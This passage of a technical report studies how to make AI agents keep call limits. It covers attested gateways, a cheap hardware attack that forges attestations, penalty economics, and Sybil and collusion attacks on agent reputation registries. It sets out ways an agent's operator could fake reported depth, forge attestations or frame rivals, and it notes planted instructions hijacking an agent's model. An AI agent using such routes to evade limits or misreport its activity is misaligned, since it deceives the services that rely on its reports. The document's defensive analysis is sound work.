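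Levin and colleagues later showed that a trinket is enough to build such a log, because the entries can stay on an ordinary disk. On the same kind of smartcard, adding an entry took 188 milliseconds with this design and 552 with A2M.

Chun and colleagues tested a software version of A2M in a file service that runs on several servers in case some misbehave. The service was about 4% slower than a similar one without A2M, and about 24% slower than a single ordinary server.

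The A2M paper also distinguishes between an honest operator whose software an attacker has taken over and a malicious operator. All five ways it describes to build A2M work in the first case, but only dedicated hardware and a service run by a trusted outsider work against a malicious operator. If C's operator is dishonest, D therefore can't rely on a log kept in an ordinary virtual machine on C's server.

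### Moving, restoring and copying a gateway

A counter in a single chip is awkward in a data centre, where programs move between machines and machines break. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) addresses rollback protection for this setting. One general approach is to keep the counter on several machines. Suppose there are five, and the gateway needs three of them to confirm every increase. Any two groups of three share at least one machine, so any three that answer after a restart will include at least one that has the latest value. Two machines can fail without stopping the gateway. This arrangement assumes that machines may crash but never report a false value, so C's operator must not control them.

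Cloning needs a different remedy, because a copy on another machine may come with a fresh counter. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) uses leases, which are permissions to run that expire, to limit the number of running copies. It combines the leases with rollback detection. If the insurers allow C one lease, a second copy of the gateway can't run alongside the first. A busy company that needs ten copies could get ten leases and divide its quota of 1,000 among the copies.

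Honest operators sometimes need a rollback too, for example after a faulty update damages their data. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier systems for treating every rollback as an attack, and presents Rebound, a system that permits only the rollbacks a policy has authorised. For call limits, the policy should let a rollback restore everything except the day's call total. If the gateway has lost that total, it should assume that C has used up its allowance.

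### An attack for less than $1,000

All these designs fail if C's operator can extract the attestation key, because C can then sign a statement that the approved gateway is running when it isn't. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that extracting such a key is possible on current servers. SecurityWeek reports that they placed a device called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the traffic.

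The processor encrypts this traffic, but according to SC Media, the encryption in Intel's and AMD's chips is deterministic. The same data stored in the same place is always encrypted the same way, so an observer can recognise repeated values. Using the recordings and equipment that cost less than $1,000, the researchers worked out secret keys from both companies' TEEs. The Hacker News (2025) reports that in some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status. The researchers could also use the stolen keys to defeat the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors and run AI programs outside any TEE.

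Chun and colleagues had expected physical attacks on tamper-resistant hardware to be too expensive in most situations. They were writing about special processors with physical shielding, whereas the interposer reads memory outside the processor. A small shielded device such as a trinket is therefore not vulnerable to this attack, though it may have other weaknesses.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Unless newer hardware fixes the vulnerability, D's operator should assume in 2026 that anyone with physical access to an affected server may be able to forge its attestation. The equipment is cheap enough to make forgery a concern even for insurance quotes. In the earlier example with nullifiers, C gained $950 worth of extra quotes in one day, roughly the price of the equipment.

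The attack is much harder for C's operator if C runs in a cloud company's data centre, because the operator has no physical access to the machine. D would then have to trust the cloud company and know where the machine is, which a signature from a genuine chip doesn't prove. If D accepted any genuine chip, C's operator could buy one server, extract its key and use it to vouch for gateways anywhere.

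D's verifier should therefore accept only machines on a list. Birkholz and colleagues describe this option and give physical access as a reason for it, since an owner may trust machines on its own premises but not those that others own. D's list could contain machines that a cloud company has confirmed are in its buildings.

### Who would adopt attested gateways?

C would do most of the work this requires, while D would get most of the benefit. C needs suitable hardware and a gateway whose code the verifier has approved. Every update changes the measurement, so after a bug fix, D may refuse C's requests until the verifier has approved the new version. If the verifier is unavailable, C may be unable to get a new result. A shared gateway from one developer would reduce this work, because all its users could rely on the same approval.

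C also has to reveal something about itself. Evidence can show C's machine type and software versions, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can use this to find machines with known weaknesses. In the passport model, C can show the details only to the verifier and give D a simple pass. Direct Anonymous Attestation proves only that a machine belongs to a large group. It would be of little use for quotas, because the insurers need to know which counter belongs to C.

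D's operator could encourage adoption by giving attested peers a larger allowance. An attested depth is harder to fake than one that C merely reports, for which a larger allowance would be unwise. The larger allowance still needs a ceiling that D could tolerate if the attestation were forged, since a new root or a stolen key would defeat it.

Attestation is most useful against peers whose operators are honest. If C's developers forget to raise the counter, or a planted instruction takes over C's model, the approved gateway still raises the counter and refuses calls above the limit. C's operator has no reason to attack the hardware in these cases, so the 2025 attack matters much less.

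## Can penalties and reputation make peers keep limits?

An operator who can forge an attestation with $1,000 of equipment will probably do so only if the extra quotes are worth more than that. Penalties and reputation rely on the same calculation. They don't prevent C from reporting a false depth or volume, but they are meant to make that unprofitable.

### When does honesty pay?

Suppose C gains g each time it cheats, somebody catches it with probability p, and being caught costs it F. On average C makes g − pF by cheating, so honesty pays if

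pF ≥ g.

If cheating brings in $1 and one case in fifty comes to light, the loss has to be at least $50.

C's operator can limit that loss by giving up C's name and returning under a new one. Let c be the full cost of doing this, including fees, a new deposit and the business lost while the new name earns trust. The operator will not accept a loss much larger than c, so penalties work only if

g ≤ pc.

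If C has a 2% chance of being caught (p) and a new name costs $50 (c), the risk of having to buy one deters only cheating that gains C up to $1, or twenty insurance quotes at five cents each. Repeated cheating doesn't change this, because C would have to buy a new name about once every fifty attempts, which still averages $1 per attempt. Under rate-limiting nullifiers, C could gain $950 in a day, so a new name would have to cost $47,500 to deter it.

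A value of 2% is realistic for p, because an audit has to take place and detect the forgery. An auditor who checks 5% of all bills and recognises 40% of the small forgeries among them, about the rate in the tests of *CoIn*, catches 2% of all small forgeries.

The condition assumes that C's operator weighs gains against losses and doesn't mind risk. A penalty won't deter a model that has read a planted instruction, but the prospect of one may persuade its operator to protect it better. The bound on F also assumes that no court or contract can impose a larger loss. A rental company that has signed a contract with D's insurer can't escape its debts by renaming its agent, so the bound matters most between strangers.

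Honest peers sometimes get penalties too. If an honest peer loses F with probability q, a peer does at least as well by being honest only if (p − q)F ≥ g. With p = 2% and q = 1%, F has to be at least a hundred times the gain from cheating. An honest peer would then lose at least that gain on average, and many would leave.

D's operator can often do more by reducing g. If the twenty insurers together allow a newcomer only twenty free quotes, it can gain at most $1, and even the weak penalty above is enough.

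### The price of a new name

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what a community loses when its members can change their names freely. In the model, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. After every round, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see what each name has done in the past.

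When players can't change their names, they can refuse to cooperate with anyone who broke the rules in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. But if new names are free, a cheat can return as a newcomer and avoid punishment. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after the first offence, but then a single typing error would end all cooperation.

A more robust solution is to make newcomers pay dues. Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway, so a player who changes names has to go through this again. The average payoff per round is then

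1 − α/(2 − α).

If a tenth of the players leave after each round, this is about 0.947, or 5% less than with full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) does noticeably better. The proof requires a large population, an α below 0.3, and a small but non-zero rate of mistakes.

Honest newcomers therefore have to accept some distrust wherever peers can freely change their names. D could ask new peers to pay in advance or keep them in the shared allowance for unknown peers. But enforcement is easier in the model than in a market of agents, because the model's public history is complete and correct. Friedman and Resnick leave aside whether players report each other's behaviour truthfully.

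They also consider an entry fee, which lets the players trust newcomers immediately. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out a poor but honest player. A deposit that a player forfeits for cheating needs an authority to decide who has cheated.

Their preferred solution is a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*. An intermediary gives each person at most one such name in each community, using a blind signature so the intermediary can't tell which name belongs to whom. People can still use ordinary names, but nobody cooperates with those who do. Among agents, the intermediary would probably have to issue these names to companies. C's operator could then get a second name by founding a second company, and c would be the cost of founding it.

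### Declaring the work still to come

Penalties are weak mainly because p is small. *Policing Congestion Response in an Internetwork using Re-feedback* (Briscoe, Jacquet and colleagues, 2005) describes a system for the internet in which reporting a false number leads to a loss almost automatically.

The internet relies on computers to send data more slowly when the route ahead is congested. The network nearest the sender can best enforce this, but congestion along the whole route is known only at the far end. With *re-feedback*, each packet carries a prediction of the congestion ahead of it.

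The method is easiest to follow for delay. A packet starts with the number 255, every router subtracts the delay it adds, and the packet arrives with 242, so the route adds 13 units of delay. The receiver reports this to the sender, which starts the next packet at 29 so that it arrives with the agreed value of 16. If the number is 24 when the packet reaches a router, the router can calculate that 8 units of delay remain on the route.

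For congestion, the agreed value on arrival is zero, and there is a check at each end of the route:

- If the sender declares too little congestion, its packets fall below zero before they arrive, and the last network discards traffic that keeps doing this.
- If the sender declares too much, the first network makes it send more slowly. That network can also sell a monthly quota of congestion, which an exaggerated number uses up sooner.

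The sender therefore does best by telling the truth. Networks can also charge each other for the congestion ahead of the traffic they hand over, so a network that ignores its customers' behaviour has to pay for the congestion they cause. *Re-ECN* (Briscoe, Jacquet and colleagues, 2014) aims to hold the party that hands over the traffic responsible for the congestion it causes or allows. D could hold C responsible in the same way, whoever came before C.

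Congestion changes constantly, so even packets from honest senders arrive slightly above or below zero. In simulations with only honest senders, the check at the far end wrongly penalised between 1 and 7 packets in 10,000. When a tenth of the senders heavily understated congestion, their penalties were clearly distinguishable from those of honest senders. As they understated it less, the difference disappeared into normal fluctuations. The simulated packets carried more precise numbers than today's packet headers have room for. The 2014 description of the protocol listed its intended status as "Historic", which suggests that its designers no longer expected the internet to adopt it.

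An equivalent for agents would ask C how much work is still to come instead of how many hops came before. The earlier proposal to charge each request by the number of further hops it asks for already does this. If C asks for too few hops, the chain ends before the work is complete, and if it asks for too many, it uses up its allowance.

D also has a reason to count down correctly. The 15 units it collects for a request with three hops left only just cover its own work and two calls with two hops left. If D made those calls with three hops left instead, it would spend 15 units on each and 31 in total, after collecting only 15.

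Three conditions that hold for packets are harder to meet for agents:

- The cost has to be predictable. Packets take the same route again and again, but two similar car orders may need very different numbers of calls. Honest agents would have to ask for a few hops too many.
- The agent at the end has to refuse work that has run out of hops. An insurer that earns money on every quote may prefer to answer.
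- A unit has to mean roughly the same everywhere. One hop may be a price lookup and another an hour of work for a language model.

### Own records and other people's reports

D can also judge C by its past behaviour. D's own records show how many requests C sent, whether it paid, and whether it suddenly stopped sending the counter it had promised to support. Nobody else can add false entries to these records. But D has none for a new peer and few for a peer that calls once a month.

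Reports from other agents would fill the gap if D could trust them. Mittal (2026) examines this problem for agents that exaggerate their abilities in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, and argues that agents do better to advertise honestly if the burden of keeping up an exaggeration through tests and repeated dealings outweighs the gain. The argument is theoretical, with no new measurements, and it assumes that agents keep their identities long enough to build up a history, whereas Friedman and Resnick's cheats abandon theirs before that.

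The people who write the reports also need to be checked. Mittal suggests that callers compare each report with their own later results and give less weight to anyone who is regularly too generous. Outside evaluators could also post a deposit, which would go to a harmed caller if repeating the test showed that they had inflated a result. Even so, an agent and a friendly evaluator can profit until callers have seen enough results of their own.

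This correction works less well for depth. A caller may eventually notice that an agent's legal summaries are wrong, but D normally never finds out that a request with a reported depth of 1 was really at depth 3. D's own experience therefore gives it little basis for judging reports about C's counting.

Old reports can also mislead after an update. Mittal recommends discarding earlier evidence and testing again when the underlying software changes. This would be sensible for counters too, since a new version of C might contain a template that writes 1 on every call.

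### Rankings built from callers' reports

*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes AgentRank-UC, which ranks agents by combining how often others call them with how well they perform. Every hour or day, each caller sends the marketplace a signed summary of its calls to each agent, including the number of calls and successes, and the quality, delay and cost.

They name four ways to cheat and several checks. The examples and the last column below are this report's own.

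| Threat | Example | Main check | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated calls | C and a friendly insurer call each other all night | The called agent confirms how many calls it received | Both sides report the same invented number |
| Inflated success | C reports that all of the friendly insurer's quotes were good | Random audits | Most false reports, since most escape an audit |
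| Hidden failures | C leaves out the insurer's wrong quotes | Random audits | The same |
| Change of identity | C comes back under a new name after a penalty | New names start with little influence | Spare names that the operator prepared months ago |

The marketplace would audit between 1% and 5% of the pairings of caller, called agent and task in each period. An agent that failed an audit could lose part of its influence, its visibility or its place in the marketplace. Krishanamachari and Rajesh argue that even rare audits make systematic cheating unattractive. By the condition above, though, the loss has to be at least 20 times the gain at an audit rate of 5%, and 100 times at 1%, even if every audit is accurate. An operator with several other names in reserve would not lose much by losing a new one with little influence.

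They also prove a limit on what a group of colluding agents can gain. An agent's usage rank has two parts. A fraction d of all rank passes from callers to the agents they call, and the marketplace hands out the rest according to fixed starting shares. A group whose starting shares add up to v can hold at most

d + (1 − d)v

of the total. With d = 0.85 and v = 5%, this is almost 86%, which sounds alarming. But the group would reach it only if every honest agent also sent all its calls to the group.

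In a more realistic case, the group's members call only each other and nobody else calls them. By the same equation, they end up with exactly their starting share of 5%, compared with 0.75% if they had called only outsiders. Fabricated calls alone can therefore raise the group's usage rank almost sevenfold, but not above its starting share.

The starting share then becomes the weak point. If every identity gets an equal share, 50 false identities among 1,000 have 5% of the total. If their operator adds 1,000 more, the false identities have 1,050 of 2,000 shares, or 52.5%. Krishanamachari and Rajesh let the marketplace give verified agents larger starting shares, but it then needs a reliable way to verify them.

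The bound on the final ranking, which also includes performance, assumes that collusion doesn't improve the group's performance scores. False reports of success would improve those scores, so the bound doesn't cover the second threat in the table. The evidence for the system comes from proofs and simulations, not from a working marketplace.

### What a public registry contains

Agents can already register and rate each other under ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains (public ledgers maintained by many computers). *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes it as a draft from August 2025 with separate registries for identities, feedback and independent checks.

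For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all identity and feedback records on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They found no working registry of independent checks on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
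| Average number of ratings per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Ratings without proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The contract that stores the ratings has only one rule against false reviews, which is that an agent's owner or authorised operator may not rate it. An owner can get around this by opening another account. Reviewers need no deposit and no proof that they used the agent, so a false review costs only the transaction fee. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of changing its score.

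A single rating can also ruin a good agent's average, because the contract accepts very large numbers, including negative ones. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

ERC-8004 includes a warning about Sybil identities, and its designers expected callers like D to choose which reviewers to include rather than rely on the plain average. That choice depends on systems for rating reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these don't exist yet.

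They recommend using the median, or an average without the extremes, so that one rating can't decide the result. This helps only if an agent has enough honest ratings. If it has four, an attacker can form a majority with five false ones, which would cost less than two cents on Base. They also recommend requiring evidence of a payment or task, which should help more, as should a deposit that reviewers lose after a successful dispute. Signed receipts could serve as evidence unless the two parties collude.

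The figures for flagged reviewers are less certain than the others because Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose accounts received their first funds from the same source. This method may also group together strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange. But the largest groups also showed other signs of automation, such as the same scores and labels on one agent after another.

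D would learn little about call limits even from honest ratings. The labels that Xiong and colleagues discuss cover things like reachability, response time, risk and revenue, but none records whether an agent counted its hops correctly.

#### Thousands of identities at one address

Some addresses received thousands of agent identities. One unidentified address on BNB Smart Chain received 3,200, and another on Ethereum received 2,500. An address on Base linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975.

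These numbers don't prove that one operator ran thousands of agents. The Nookplot address transferred 6,909 of its identities to different addresses, so it seems to have registered them for other people. Xiong and colleagues point out that a platform can register agents without operating them. The two unidentified addresses could belong to similar services, or to operators collecting spare names. From the number alone, D can conclude only that registration is cheap enough for somebody to do it thousands of times.

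An ERC-8004 identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, so C's operator might buy a used name with good ratings instead of earning them. The cost c is then no higher than the price of such a name. The blockchain records transfers, so D's operator could ignore any ratings from before the latest transfer.

A signature made with a registered key shows D that the same key holder has returned, but not how many other keys that holder has. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should connect its operator, service address, software version, payment authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. The operator matters most for penalties, because if D knew it, D could apply one limit and one record to all of that operator's agents.

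### Narrowing down the blame

An auditor can sometimes identify a bad peer from records of several incidents, even if no single incident is enough. Suppose the auditor has to blame both agents at every broken hand-over in a signed trace, and agent C breaks a hand-over with each of ten partners. C then appears in ten blamed pairs, while each partner appears in only one.

Briscoe and colleagues use a similar method for packets. The check at the far end records the addresses on packets it has penalised. If an address turns up more often than chance would explain, traffic with that address goes through a separate, more sensitive check. Honest traffic that shares the address also goes through this check and may be harmed as a result.

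With agents, the method needs a lot of data. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents are bad and cause a blamed hand-over in 10% of their tasks, while accidents lead to blame in 1% of an honest agent's tasks. (These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out the extra blame that honest agents get from working with bad ones.)

| Tasks recorded per agent | Blame needed for a penalty | Bad agents found, of 10 | Honest agents penalised, of 990 |
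|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 or more | 6 | 17 |
| 100 | 5 or more | 10 | 3 |

With 20 tasks per agent, most penalised agents are innocent. With 100, the method works fairly well, but rated agents in the ERC-8004 registries had between 2 and 7 ratings on average. A bad agent can also keep its record short by changing its name, or cheat so rarely that it looks like an honest agent with an unreliable server.

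False accusations are a greater danger. C's operator could use fifty identities to work with a rival insurer and have each identity break one hand-over. The rival would then appear in fifty blamed pairs and each false identity in only one, so the method would identify the rival as the culprit. Counting accusations per operator would prevent this, if the auditor knew which identities belonged together. Laws and colleagues also expect some malicious agents to persuade an honest agent to carry out the harmful step, so that the honest agent gets blamed.

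D is therefore safer treating an accusation as a reason to investigate than as a reason to punish. In Briscoe and colleagues' design, the check at the far end can send hints about suspicious traffic to networks earlier on the path. Those networks don't need proof of who sent a hint, because they can test the traffic themselves before acting.

If reports about C led D to check half of C's claims instead of 2%, the $50 price of a new name would deter false claims that gain C up to $25, instead of $1. If a report were false, an honest C would face some extra checks but lose no business. D can check claims about volume by asking other insurers for their receipts. To check a claimed depth, D would need records from the agents before C, and it may not know who they are.
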